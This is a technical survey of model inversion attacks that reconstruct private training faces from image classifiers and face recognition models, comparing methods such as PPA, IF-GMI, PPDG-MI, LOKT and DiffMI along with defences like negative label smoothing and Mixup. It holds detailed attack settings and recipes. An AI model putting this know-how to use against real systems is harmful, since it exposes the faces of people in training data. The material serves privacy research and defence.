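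MetFaces is a small collection, and few of its faces have dark skin. With a generator trained on it, attack accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points on FaceScrub and by 41 to 46 points on CelebA. The attack recovered the features of some people and failed on others, which Plug and Play Attacks attributes to the lack of variety in MetFaces. A generator can't produce a face that is too different from everything in its training data, whichever classifier guides the search.

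FID would have been a poor predictor of these results. By that measure, both generators' training sets are closer to CelebA than to FaceScrub (59 against 78 for FFHQ, and 94 against 104 for MetFaces), yet the attack did worse on CelebA with both generators. The classifiers may be the reason. Those trained on CelebA had to distinguish nearly twice as many people, with about 27 training photographs per person compared with 64 in FaceScrub. They classified 85% to 87% of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 94% to 95% for the FaceScrub classifiers.

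The dog results also need careful interpretation. The private photographs show whole scenes, sometimes with several dogs or with people, so they differ a lot in style from the portraits in AFHQ Dogs, but the two datasets share some breeds. The generator was therefore trained on examples of some of the attacked classes, which never happens in the face experiments if nobody in the public data is also in the classifier's training data. The evaluation model also classified 92% to 95% of the reconstructions correctly, compared with 80% of unseen real photographs, even when these were cropped to the dog. This is probably because a clear frontal view of a typical spaniel is easier to classify than most photographs of real spaniels.

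### The minor adjustments

These are the settings behind the two tables above.

| Private data | Generator trained on | Centre crop | Step size | Steps | Starting samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 800 pixels | 0.005 | 50 | 2,000 |
| FaceScrub | MetFaces | 800 pixels | 0.005 | 70 | 2,000 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 800 pixels | 0.005 | 70 | 5,000 |
| CelebA | MetFaces | 800 pixels | 0.005 | 70 | 5,000 |
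| Stanford Dogs | AFHQ Dogs | none | 0.01 | 100 | 2,000 |

For dogs, the researchers also let random crops during the search go down to 75% of the area instead of 90%. They used more starting samples for CelebA to make up for its larger number of people.

Within each row the settings are identical for every architecture, so an attacker who has attacked one FaceScrub classifier can attack the next with the same settings. Moving to other private data or another generator requires some adjustment. The crop depends on how tightly the private photographs frame the face, and Struppek and colleagues assume that the attacker roughly knows their style and size. Otherwise, they suggest, the attacker could try several settings and compare the resulting images. That comparison is difficult for someone who has never seen the person and has no evaluation model, because a high score from the target classifier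 doesn't mean that a reconstruction is good.

### Which parts of the attack matter

To find out what each part contributes, Struppek and colleagues changed one at a time and repeated the attack on the FaceScrub ResNeSt-101.

| Change to the attack | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.95 |
| No random crops during the search | 92.48 |
| Random choice of starting faces | 90.25 |
| Images resized to 299 pixels instead of 224 | 88.65 |
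| No centre crop | 84.48 |
| Images resized to 168 pixels instead of 224 | 81.00 |
| No final selection | 80.46 |
| Discriminator added to the loss | 79.43 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the Poincaré loss | 76.02 |
| BigGAN instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.66 |

The final selection stage only chooses which images to keep, but leaving it out lowers attack accuracy by 13 points. The attack accuracies above therefore describe the best quarter of the images. They are a fair measure for an attacker who needs only a few good portraits, but they can hide differences between targets.

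Peng and colleagues reran PPA on FaceScrub without the final selection, as the baseline for their own method. Attack accuracy was 81.5% for ResNet-18, 76.3% for DenseNet-121 and 71.4% for ResNeSt-50. That is a spread of 10 points, compared with less than 2.5 for the same architectures in the original experiments, which used selection. Peng and colleagues also trained their own targets and attacked only the first 100 people, so the two sets of results differ in more than selection. Still, the search seems to work noticeably better on some architectures, and selection seems to make up much of the difference by discarding more failures on the others.

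The random crops contribute only 1.5 points, which is odd given how much the attack relies on them in principle. One crop per step may be too few. Peng and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, mirrored and slightly rotated copies of the image at each step. This raised attack accuracy on the three FaceScrub targets by 9 to 13 points but took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long.

Image size affects how well the attack works. The target classifiers were trained on 224-pixel images and accept other sizes without an error message, but shrinking the images to 168 pixels lowered the attack's success by 13 points, and enlarging them to 299 lowered it by 5. An attacker who steals only the weights may have to find the right size by trial and error.

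Even with the best of the three step sizes the researchers tried, cross-entropy was 18 points worse. Its images were more varied, though. About 9% of the private photographs fell within the range of the reconstructions in feature space, compared with 0.6% for the standard attack. That fits the idea that cross-entropy leaves each face close to its starting point, since the 200 starting faces would then remain different from one another.

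The researchers trained BigGAN, an older type of generator, on FFHQ themselves. It produced poorer images than StyleGAN2 and gave by far the lowest score. They did little to tune it and expect that more work would narrow the gap. PPA can use any generator without retraining its other parts, but its results depend heavily on the generator's quality.

### Against the older attacks

Struppek and colleagues also compared PPA with GMI, KEDMI and VMI on a single target, a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. All the generators were trained on FFHQ.

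| Attack | Attack accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13.11 | 77.8 |
| KEDMI | 5.72 | 207.1 |
| VMI | 61.63 | 63.3 |
| PPA | 88.46 | 41.7 |

GMI and KEDMI were developed on 64 by 64 pixel images. Plug and Play Attacks added two upsampling layers to their generators and two blocks to their discriminators to produce 256 by 256 images. It also cropped the FFHQ images first, which made the task easier, and tried several step sizes and search lengths for KEDMI. But an FID of 207 suggests that the enlarged KEDMI generator had trouble producing faces at all. We therefore can't tell how much of KEDMI's 5.72% result comes from fitting a generator to the target and how much from running an old GAN design at four times its intended width. KEDMI had reached 72% to 81% in its original setting, where the public and private images both came from CelebA.

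The comparison with VMI is more informative because both attacks used the same StyleGAN2, so the 27-point gap must come from the search and what follows it. VMI's score is for the Gaussian version, which is faster than the version with flows and usually a little weaker. PPA also kept the best 50 of 200 images for each person, whereas the other attacks generated 50 and kept them all. If selection helped as much here as on the ResNeSt-101, it accounts for about half of the gap. The other attacks could have used this step too, especially VMI, which can draw any number of images once it has fitted a distribution.

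PPA itself did worse with this smaller generator than with the downloaded one, which had given 95.48% on a FaceScrub ResNet-18.

### Same recipe, different networks

The 13 FaceScrub classifiers have different architectures but were trained in nearly the same way. All started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Struppek and colleagues then trained them for 100 passes over the same 34,090 faces, with the same optimiser, learning rate and random crops, colour changes and mirroring. The evaluation model followed almost the same recipe. The attack's final selection relies on scores that hold up under cropping, and all 13 targets were trained on randomly cropped photographs.

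Other researchers have since attacked networks they trained themselves, with less uniform results. For an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 92.7%. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023), a later study by members of the same group, reported 94.3%. Zhang, Lan and colleagues got 85.9%, and Smith and colleagues 82.3%. Small differences in training, data or the number of images may explain the variation. For example, FaceScrub is distributed as a list of links, and the first team could still download only 37,878 of its 106,863 photographs. The 12-point range for this one architecture is twice the range across all 13 in the original experiments, so the ranking of architectures there probably means little.

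Some differences in architecture do matter. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, studied the shortcuts that carry a signal past one or more layers of a network. In a ResNet, a block with input $z_i$ produces $z_i + g_i(z_i)$, so its layers only have to learn a correction $g_i$. When a gradient travels back through the block, it is multiplied by

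$$1 + \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_i}$$

and the 1 lets it through even if the layers themselves would weaken it. Koh and colleagues suspected that this helps the attacker as much as it helps training. They removed the shortcuts from the last stage of each network, trained it again on FaceScrub and ran PPA with its published settings.

Attack accuracy fell from 83.0% to 58.7% for ResNet-101 and from 88.1% to 24.5% for DenseNet-121. The altered networks also classified real photographs less accurately, which by itself can make an attack harder. The researchers therefore compared versions with similar test accuracy, saved at different points in training. The drop was then around 10 to 15 points for ResNets and 30 to 35 for DenseNets. The altered ResNet-101 still gave the reconstructions scores close to 1, so the search had succeeded in producing high-scoring images, but they showed the wrong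 faces.

The presence of shortcuts seems to matter during training but not during the attack. RepVGG networks train with shortcuts, then merge them into ordinary layers that compute exactly the same function. Koh and colleagues attacked three of these networks before and after the merge, and attack accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point. Accuracy ranged from 86% for the smallest network to 66% for another. The experiments on the original 13 architectures could not have revealed this, because all of those architectures have some kind of shortcut.

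Changes to the training method have had even larger effects. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting trained several copies of ResNet-152 with the same data, random seeds and settings, changing only the labels. Normally the label for a photograph is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Positive label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident, moves part of the 1 to the other classes. Negative label smoothing does the opposite. With three classes and a smoothing factor of −0.3, it changes the label (1, 0, 0) to (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises the network for giving any weight to a wrong class.

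PPA with default settings reached 94.3% on the ordinary FaceScrub network, 95.2% on the one with positive smoothing and 14.3% on the one with negative smoothing. Negative smoothing lowered the classifier's test accuracy by only 3.4 points. On CelebA, PPA reached 81.8% on the ordinary network and 26.4% on the negatively smoothed one.

The researchers then looked at each stage of the attack separately. They used each of the three FaceScrub networks to select faces from the same pool of 10,000 generated images. The faces selected with the negatively smoothed network resembled the target people less, and they led to worse reconstructions even when the attack then used the ordinary network for the search. Negative smoothing harmed the search stage most. On the ordinary network, the gradient pointed in much the same direction from one step to the next, while on the negatively smoothed one it often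 turned at a right angle or even reversed. Smoothing had little effect on the final selection, where all three networks worked about equally well for picking the best images from the same set of finished reconstructions.

Negative smoothing is a deliberate defence, so an attacker might not meet it often. Mixup is more common. It trains the classifier on blends of two photographs, with their labels blended in the same proportion, and many developers use it just to improve the classifier. Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested it against PPA with the original settings, on two architectures and both sets of faces. The table gives attack accuracy in percent.

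| Private data | Architecture | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 85.93 | 10.93 |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 90.06 | 17.20 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 73.26 | 19.01 |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 65.07 | 27.20 |

With ordinary training, switching architectures changes attack accuracy by 4 points on FaceScrub and 8 on CelebA. Training with Mixup instead lowers it by 38 to 75 points. The Mixup-trained models are still good face classifiers, since their test accuracy fell by at most 4 points and rose slightly for DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub.

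Even a change that leaves every prediction the same can make the attack less accurate. Zhang, Lan and colleagues multiplied all the raw outputs of an ordinary classifier by a constant, which makes its scores more extreme without changing which person comes first. Attack accuracy dropped from 90% to 56%. Such a constant doesn't affect the Poincaré loss, because $u$ divides it out. If the attack used that loss throughout, the whole drop must have come from the two selection stages, which use the scores. The scaling didn't change what the network had learned about faces, so in this case at least the generator can't have caused the drop.

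## Changing how the shared prior is used: MIRROR, IF-GMI, PPDG-MI and Plug-In Inversion

In the PPA experiments, the generator's weights stayed fixed and the search could change only one vector of 512 numbers. An attacker with a downloaded generator can also limit the search more tightly, let it change the generator's internal values, or retrain the generator slightly for each person. More freedom helps an attack reach faces that the generator rarely produces, but it also makes the attack more likely to produce an image that only the target classifier recognises.

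### MIRROR: staying close to typical faces

An and colleagues introduced MIRROR in 2022, the same year as PPA. Like PPA, it searches a StyleGAN trained without the target classifier. Zhou and colleagues identify its distinct contributions as its method of limiting the search and a genetic algorithm that replaces gradients under black-box access.

PPA gives every layer of the generator the same vector $w$. W+ space is more flexible and gives each layer its own vector. In a StyleGAN with 18 layers, this means adjusting 18 times as many numbers. Photo-editing methods use W+ because it can represent almost any face, so it seems well suited to reconstructing a stranger's face.

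MIRROR reports that searching in W+ easily reached a very low loss but produced unnatural faces. It attributes this to the difference between editing and inversion. An editing method has a reference photograph to match, which rules out most wrong answers. An attacker has only the classification loss, and many images that resemble no one satisfy it. The extra freedom of W+ therefore brings back the problem of the pixel attack. Even the ordinary search with a single $w$ gave unnatural faces when it was unconstrained.

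MIRROR limits the search by clipping. Whenever a number moves too far from its average, the attack sets it back to the edge of an allowed range:

$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(p_i,\ \mu_i - \sigma_i),\ \mu_i + \sigma_i\big)$$

Here $p$ is the vector $w$ before the mapping network's last activation function is applied, where its values roughly follow a normal distribution. The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ depend only on the generator, so the attacker can calculate them once and reuse them for every target.

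In one test, the developers attacked a ResNet-50 to reconstruct images of 100 people, using either clipping or a distance penalty added to the loss. The ResNet-50 assigned every image from both versions to the right person. A second classifier did so for 81.5% of the images made with clipping and 56% of those made with the penalty.

Clipping can make reconstructions less accurate when the private images are unlike anything in the public data. The developers also attacked a classifier of 12 cat breeds and two kinds of tiger, using a generator trained on cats. Most of the cats were reconstructed well, including their eye colour. The tigers had the right fur but still looked like cats.

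### IF-GMI: searching inside the generator

By contrast, the IF-GMI attack from *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights of a downloaded StyleGAN2 fixed and adjusts its intermediate features, the values that pass between its layers. It is meant for the case where PPA is weakest, when the public and private images differ a lot.

The attack first cuts the synthesis network into four blocks:

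$$G = G_4 \circ G_3 \circ G_2 \circ G_1$$

It then optimises $w$ with the Poincaré loss, as PPA does. Running $G_1$ on the result gives the first intermediate feature $f_1$, a stack of small grids of numbers. From here on the attack treats $f_1$ as something it can change directly, together with the vectors for the remaining layers. Once it has improved $f_1$, it runs $G_2$ to get $f_2$, improves that, and does the same with $f_3$ before $G_4$ makes the final image. At stage $i$ the problem is

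$$\min_{f_i,\, w}\ L\big(T(G_4 \circ \cdots \circ G_{i+1}(f_i, w)),\, c\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert f_i - f_i^{0} \rVert_1 \le r_i$$

where $f_i^0$ is the feature at the start of the stage and $r_i$ is the largest total change allowed. A similar limit applies to $w$.

The search takes 50 steps on $w$ and then 10 on each feature against FaceScrub classifiers, and 70 and then 25 against CelebA classifiers. The feature steps optimise far more numbers than PPA does. The third block of a standard StyleGAN2 outputs 512 grids of 16 by 16 values, or about 131,000 numbers, nearly as many as the target classifiers' colour input images contain.

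The table compares attack accuracy in percent with the MetFaces generator.

| Private data | Target classifier | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 73.1 | 90.4 |
| FaceScrub | ResNeSt-101 | 75.0 | 92.2 |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-169 | 79.8 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 39.6 | 81.7 |
| CelebA | ResNeSt-101 | 37.1 | 81.4 |
| CelebA | DenseNet-169 | 30.9 | 67.0 |

(Elsewhere, the same paper gives the figure for ResNet-152 on CelebA as 78.4%.) With the better FFHQ generator, the gains on the same targets were only 3 to 5 points on FaceScrub and about 11 on CelebA.

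A lack of variety in the artworks can't fully explain PPA's poor results with MetFaces, because IF-GMI did much better with a generator trained on the same artworks. Apparently, the generator's later layers could produce some of the faces that PPA missed, but no single $w$ led to them. FaceNet's feature distances support this. The average fell for all six targets, from 0.94–1.12 with PPA to 0.82–0.90 with IF-GMI.

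MIRROR's results with W+ suggest that so much freedom should have produced unnatural faces. The limit $r_i$ was meant to prevent this, but it seems to have very little effect. When Qiu and colleagues removed it in a test on 100 people from CelebA, attack accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.5%, and the FID hardly changed. The short stages may matter more, since each one starts from an already plausible face and has little time to distort it.

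Signs of the problem remain. In another test, the researchers adjusted only one intermediate feature and varied which block it came from. Attack accuracy was about 83% for every block from the fourth to the seventh, but the FID rose from 46 to 57. As a set, the images were becoming less like the private photographs, and the evaluation model didn't detect it. On Stanford Dogs, IF-GMI raised attack accuracy from 95.0% to 98.2%, although its images were further from the nearest private photographs in feature space than PPA's. Ho and colleagues later re-scored attacks including IF-GMI with a different kind of judge.

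Like PPA, IF-GMI reuses its prior and most of its settings across target classifiers. The step counts depend on the private data and stay the same for every architecture. The number of blocks is harder to justify because Qiu and colleagues chose it for each pair of public and private datasets by attacking ten classes and comparing attack accuracy, which requires an evaluation model. A real attacker would have to guess the number or copy the published value.

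IF-GMI also lost less accuracy than PPA against BiDO, a defence that trains a classifier to keep less information about its input. In attacks on a FaceScrub ResNet-152 that used the MetFaces generator and targeted the first 100 people, BiDO lowered PPA's accuracy from 61.9% to 35.6% and IF-GMI's from 90.6% to 76.5%.

### PPDG-MI: retraining the generator on its own reconstructions

A fixed generator rarely produces faces close to the private ones by chance. In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by mixing private photographs into the public data in steps of 20%. Two older attacks worked better as the mixture came closer to the private data. An attacker has no private photographs to add, so their attack, PPDG-MI, uses its best reconstructions instead.

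To attack person 12, the attacker first runs PPA on 100 starting vectors, ranks the results as PPA's final selection does, and keeps the best five or ten. The attacker then retrains the generator to produce faces like these more often and restarts the attack on person 12 with the new generator.

The simplest version of the third step handles one reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at a time:

$$z_p = \arg\min_z\ d\big(\hat{x}, G_\theta(z)\big) - \lambda D\big(G_\theta(z)\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta\ d\big(\hat{x}, G_\theta(z_p)\big)$$

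The distance $d$ compares two images by their features in a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. The first formula finds a latent vector whose face resembles $\hat{x}$ and scores highly under the discriminator $D$, which usually means the generator produces such faces often. The second keeps that latent vector fixed and changes the generator's weights $\theta$ to move the face closer to $\hat{x}$.

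Leaving out the discriminator lowered attack accuracy by roughly 13 to 22%. This discriminator only helps choose which part of the generator's output to change, whereas the one that made PPA worse acted on the reconstruction itself.

The best version overall compares whole sets of images using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance. The table gives its attack accuracy in percent after one round of retraining, with an FFHQ generator.

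| Target classifier | CelebA, PPA | CelebA, PPDG-MI | FaceScrub, PPA | FaceScrub, PPDG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.80 | 88.53 | 83.19 | 87.02 |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.74 | 84.02 | 77.13 | 85.55 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 64.52 | 72.99 | 73.65 | 78.35 |

Both attacks skipped PPA's final selection and took 70 search steps each, which PPDG-MI split into 35 before the retraining and 35 after it. So the gain of 4 to 8 points doesn't come from extra queries to the target. The gap between the easiest and hardest target stayed at about 16 points on CelebA and 9 on FaceScrub. Adapting the generator helped against every architecture, but ResNeSt-50 remained harder to attack.

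The generator starts as a public download, but retraining makes it dependent on the target. The attack uses the target's gradients to shape the reconstructions and its scores to select which ones to keep, so the new weights contain information from the target and possibly some of its errors. The weights are also specific to one person, and the published algorithm restores the original ones before moving on to the next person. In contrast, PLG-MI's generator covers everyone in a classifier.

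An attacker can therefore reuse the downloaded generator but has to repeat the retraining for each person in each new classifier. In one test this took about two minutes per person, so all 530 people in FaceScrub would take more than 17 hours. Retraining on several people together is faster, but in a test on small images it lowered attack accuracy from 85.4% to 81.4%. Peng and colleagues did not test whether a generator tuned to one person would also help against another classifier trained to recognize that person, though PLG-MI's results suggest that it might.

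The method also depends on good first reconstructions. With an older attack that produced poor images, retraining lowered accuracy against one face.evoLVe target from 71.8% to 60.5%. Trying to match the generator's whole output to 10,000 reconstructions at once reduced PPA's accuracy from 84.3% to 17.6%. More rounds of the gentler retraining kept raising attack accuracy, but some people's reconstructed faces got visibly worse while their scores stayed high. Peng and colleagues consider this a weakness of the measure.

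A better generator also doesn't help much when the search itself is the problem. Against a ResNet-152 trained with negative label smoothing, PPA reached 11.4% and the best version of PPDG-MI reached 16.3%. Smith and colleagues got a far larger gain by retuning the search.

### Diffusion models as fixed priors

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Most inversion attacks that use diffusion models train a separate one for each target. Diff-MI does this, and so does Unstoppable, a 2024 attack that Zhou and colleagues describe. Unstoppable needs only label access to the target and trains its diffusion model on auxiliary images that the target has labelled.

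Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, instead used one unconditional diffusion model, which generates faces without any label, against four face recognition models. (Diff-MI and DiffMI are different attacks.) The face recognition models turn a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and treat two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. Unlike classifiers, they have no fixed list of people. The attacker has somebody's stored embedding and looks for a face that matches it. That person need not have been in the model's training data.

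The attacker first prepares a pool of noise inputs that look statistically normal and produce a detectable face. Like PPA's 2,000 random faces, this pool works for any target. The attack picks the inputs whose faces best match the stolen embedding, then adjusts them in small steps. Large changes are risky because the denoising model was trained on pure Gaussian noise. If an input no longer resembles that noise, the denoising steps can produce halos and patchy textures, and the target may still accept the damaged face.

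DiffMI stops before the match is as close as possible, because past a certain limit, fitting the image more closely to the target model makes other models less likely to recognise it. The limit is the highest similarity that the target model gives to two different real photographs of the same person. The attacker only has to recalculate this limit for each new target model and can reuse the generator unchanged.

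The researchers judged success by whether recognition models other than the target identified the person. DiffMI succeeded in 84% to 93% of cases against systems designed to resist inversion, and beat the best earlier attack that used a fixed GAN by 4 to 10 points. This is good evidence for prior reuse across embedding models, but weaker evidence for reuse across classifiers, because an embedding describes one particular photograph in detail, while an attacker who inverts a class starts with only its number. Wang and colleagues' overview of earlier work also lists PriDM, a 2025 attack that uses a fixed diffusion model on a closed set of people.

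### Attacks without a generator

*Plug-In Inversion* (2022) drops the learned prior and optimises the image directly. Earlier methods of this kind kept the image natural by adding penalties, such as one on large differences between neighbouring pixels, but the penalty settings had to be retuned for each network. Plug-In Inversion instead uses augmentations, which are random changes made to the image before it is passed to the classifier. They serve the same purpose as PPA's random crops.

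The researchers tuned the augmentations on one ResNet-50, then applied the same settings to a wide range of architectures with different input sizes. The main exception was the number of altered copies processed together, which depended on available memory. The targets included vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compare the patches with each other. PPA showed that settings could be reused across a narrower range of architectures, since its 13 classifiers were all convolutional networks.

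This task is easier than reconstructing a face that matches one person, though. The classifiers recognise general objects from ImageNet, and an image can clearly show a bee or a ship without matching any particular one. The augmentations also supply no knowledge of how faces look, and the earlier pixel search failed on deep face classifiers, so there is little reason to expect these settings to recover private identities.

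*Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) presents a "fast and transferable" inversion method for vision transformers. It aims to produce synthetic images that can replace missing training data when somebody compresses a model or trains another one to imitate it, not to reveal private data. "Transferable" here means that the images are useful for training another model. The word doesn't refer to settings, although settings can also transfer.

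Patch Rebirth Inversion starts with random pixels and optimises all the patches together. When the image is divided into four parts, it pauses every 1,000 steps of a 4,000-step run and removes a quarter of the image's patches, choosing those that receive the most attention from the network. The removed patches form one incomplete training image, and optimisation continues on the rest. Patches that looked useless early on often develop recognisable content later, which is the "rebirth" in the name. Each run yields four incomplete images and takes less computation than optimising the full image throughout, because the later steps involve fewer patches.

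Heo and Choi tested the images by fine-tuning a compressed DeiT-Base on them. This vision transformer classified 81.7% of ImageNet test images correctly before compression. With weights stored in 4 bits instead of 32, it reached 80.15% after training on these images and 80.19% after training on images from the slower standard method. In another test, a student network that had seen only synthetic images of the class "airplane" learned to recognise all ten classes in a small dataset reasonably well.

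Such images would make poor reconstructions. The student could learn about other classes because the "airplane" images also contained features that were not specific to airplanes, and the original classifier's predictions for them were often uncertain. An attacker who wants to identify person 12 needs an image with the features that set this person apart from everyone else.

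## LOKT and related attacks: inverting a substitute when the target is hidden

Most of the attacks described so far optimise an image against the target classifier. When the target's weights are hidden, an attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate it and invert the surrogate instead. The attack then depends on cross-model recognition, because an image that only the surrogate recognises is useless to the attacker. Everything the surrogate has learned about person 12 comes from the target's outputs on the attacker's queries.

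### Reconstructions that fit one network too closely

Even with white-box access, many reconstructions work only on the network that the attacker used to make them. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) ran KEDMI against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, then passed 1,500 of the reconstructions through a VGG16 trained on the same people. For 26.7% of them, the loss was low on the ResNet-152 but high on the VGG16. The researchers call this model inversion overfitting. The reconstruction matches accidents of one network's weights instead of the person's features, much as an overfitted classifier learns the noise in its training data.

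An attacker can't run this check, because training the VGG16 took the private photographs. Chen and colleagues had already raised KEDMI's accuracy by attacking three classifiers of the same people at once, but an attacker usually has just one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore make extra classifiers by distillation, which means training new networks to reproduce the target's scores on public photographs. The new networks have different architectures from the target, so they are unlikely to share its accidents. The attack then minimises the average loss over all of them:

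$$L_{\text{aug}}(x, c) = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[L\big(T(x), c\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M_i(x), c\big)\right]$$

Here $x = G(z)$, and $M_1$ to $M_N$ are the distilled networks. The main experiments use three of them, all from the EfficientNet family.

The full method, LOMMA, also replaces cross-entropy. Cross-entropy falls when the raw output for person 12 rises, but also when the outputs for other people fall, which doesn't necessarily make the face look more like person 12. The new loss is

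$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\,p^{\top} w_c + \lambda\, \lVert p - p_{\text{reg}} \rVert^2$$

where $p$ holds the image's features in the second-to-last layer and $w_c$ the last layer's weights for class $c$, so that $p^{\top} w_c$ is the raw output for that class. The search could lower the first term just by making all the features larger. The second term prevents this by keeping $p$ near $p_{\text{reg}}$, a typical set of features that the attacker estimates from 5,000 public photographs.

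The table gives attack accuracy in percent with each change and with both. The private and public images all come from CelebA.

| Attack | Target classifier | Original | Distilled networks | New loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | VGG16 | 19.1 | 51.7 | 69.7 | 77.6 |
| GMI | ResNet-152 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 78.5 | 82.4 |
| GMI | face.evoLve | 27.1 | 74.1 | 61.7 | 82.3 |
| KEDMI | VGG16 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
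| KEDMI | ResNet-152 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| KEDMI | face.evoLve | 81.4 | 85.1 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| VMI | ResNet-34 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 68.3 | 74.9 |

Distilled networks alone add 31 to 47 points to GMI's accuracy but only 4 to 8 to KEDMI's. Once KEDMI has the new loss, they add about one point at most. They help more when the public data is less suitable. With FFHQ, they add 3 to 10 points to KEDMI with the new loss.

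The new loss made KEDMI's images, as a set, less like the private photographs, a drawback that attack accuracy doesn't measure. It raised the FID from 25–31 to 34–42 across the three targets, while the distilled networks left it almost unchanged.

The choice of distilled networks also affects the result. Against the ResNet-152, one EfficientNet added less than a point to KEDMI's accuracy, and four added 5 points. Three DenseNets added 8.5 points, twice as much as three EfficientNets. Each figure has a margin of 2 to 4 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

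The extra networks make each search slower. Reconstructing 300 people with KEDMI took 0.60 hours on one GPU instead of 0.35. The attacker also has to distil new networks for every target classifier, but can reuse them for everyone in that classifier.

### BREP-MI: searching with labels alone

LOMMA still needs the target's gradients. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BREP-MI, the first attack to use only predicted classes. BREP-MI runs its search on the target itself, without a surrogate. It relies on the idea that a typical image of person 12 lies inside the region that the target labels as person 12, far from the boundary with other people.

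The attacker first samples faces from an ordinary GAN until the target labels one of them as person 12. This face usually looks nothing like the person. Around its latent vector $z$, the attacker then picks $N$ random points at distance $R$, generates their images and asks the target for a label for each. The direction of the next step is

$$\hat{g}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

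where $u_n$ is a random direction, and $\Phi$ is 0 if the target still predicts person 12 and −1 if it predicts anyone else. The failures thus push $z$ away from themselves. If the new $z$ falls outside the region, the attacker discards the step and samples again. When all $N$ points succeed, the attacker enlarges $R$ and continues. The search ends when it can't fit a larger sphere into the region, and the centre of the largest one gives the reconstruction.

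Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, $\hat{g}$ points on average in nearly the same direction as the true gradient once $R$ is large enough. For a deep network, their guarantee improves with $R$ at first and then weakens, because labels far from $z$ carry little information about the gradient at $z$.

The GAN doesn't depend on the target, so an attacker can reuse it unchanged. However, the attacker has to find a starting face and run a separate search for every person in every new classifier.

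### LOKT: training a surrogate from labels

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who also developed LOMMA, introduced LOKT in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023). LOKT trains a surrogate on the labels the target returns, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate.

The obvious way to train a surrogate, having the target label the public photographs, works poorly because some private people resemble hardly anyone in the public data. The target labels few or no photographs as these people, so the surrogate can't learn what sets them apart. When the researchers tried this with KEDMI as the white-box attack, attack accuracy was 5.9%. Balancing the classes with altered copies of the photographs raised it to only 9.6%.

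LOKT has the target label generated images instead. It starts from a known type of conditional GAN, the ACGAN, whose discriminator has two outputs. One judges whether an image is real, and the other, $C$, predicts whom it shows. The generator takes a random vector $z$ and a label $y$ and produces an image $x_f = G(z, y)$, which should show person $y$. The attacker sends this image to the target and gets back a label $\tilde{y} = T(x_f)$. With $x_p$ as a public photograph, the discriminator's loss is

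$$L_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f) - \mathbb{E}\log P(\text{real} \mid x_p) - \mathbb{E}\log P(c = \tilde{y} \mid x_f)$$

An ordinary ACGAN would have $y$ in the last term. Suppose the generator tries to draw person 12, but the target labels the result as person 40. LOKT trains $C$ to answer 40, so $C$ gradually learns to classify faces as the target does. The generator's own loss is

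$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f) - \mathbb{E}\log P(c = y \mid x_f)$$

which rewards images that pass as real and that $C$ assigns to the intended person. The attacker can't use the target here because a bare label has no gradient, so $C$ takes its place. At first the intended label almost never matched the target's. As training went on the two agreed more often, though less so with FFHQ as the public data than with CelebA.

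LOKT thus gets a generator much like PLG-MI's, but from labels alone.

The attacker can now choose from three surrogates. The first is the discriminator with its output $C$, which is ready as soon as the GAN is trained. The second is a separate DenseNet-161, trained on 500 images per person generated by the attacker and labelled by the target. The third is a group of three DenseNets trained on the same labelled images and attacked together, as in LOMMA. The attacker then runs PLG-MI's search on the chosen surrogate for 600 steps, using LOKT's generator instead of PLG-MI's.

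The researchers chose DenseNets after training 12 architectures on private photographs and attacking each one. The DenseNets were generally the most vulnerable, which fits the finding of Koh and colleagues that DenseNets become much less vulnerable when their shortcuts are removed. A real attacker couldn't repeat that test but could use its result to choose a DenseNet. The owner of a hidden classifier can choose an architecture that resists inversion, but cannot control the surrogate's architecture.

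### Does a high score on the surrogate mean a high score on the target?

The search produces images that the surrogate scores highly, but the attack succeeds only if the target scores them highly too. The attacker sees only the target's labels, so an image that the target assigned to person 12 with 99% confidence has the same label in the surrogate's training data as one it assigned to person 12 with 30% confidence.

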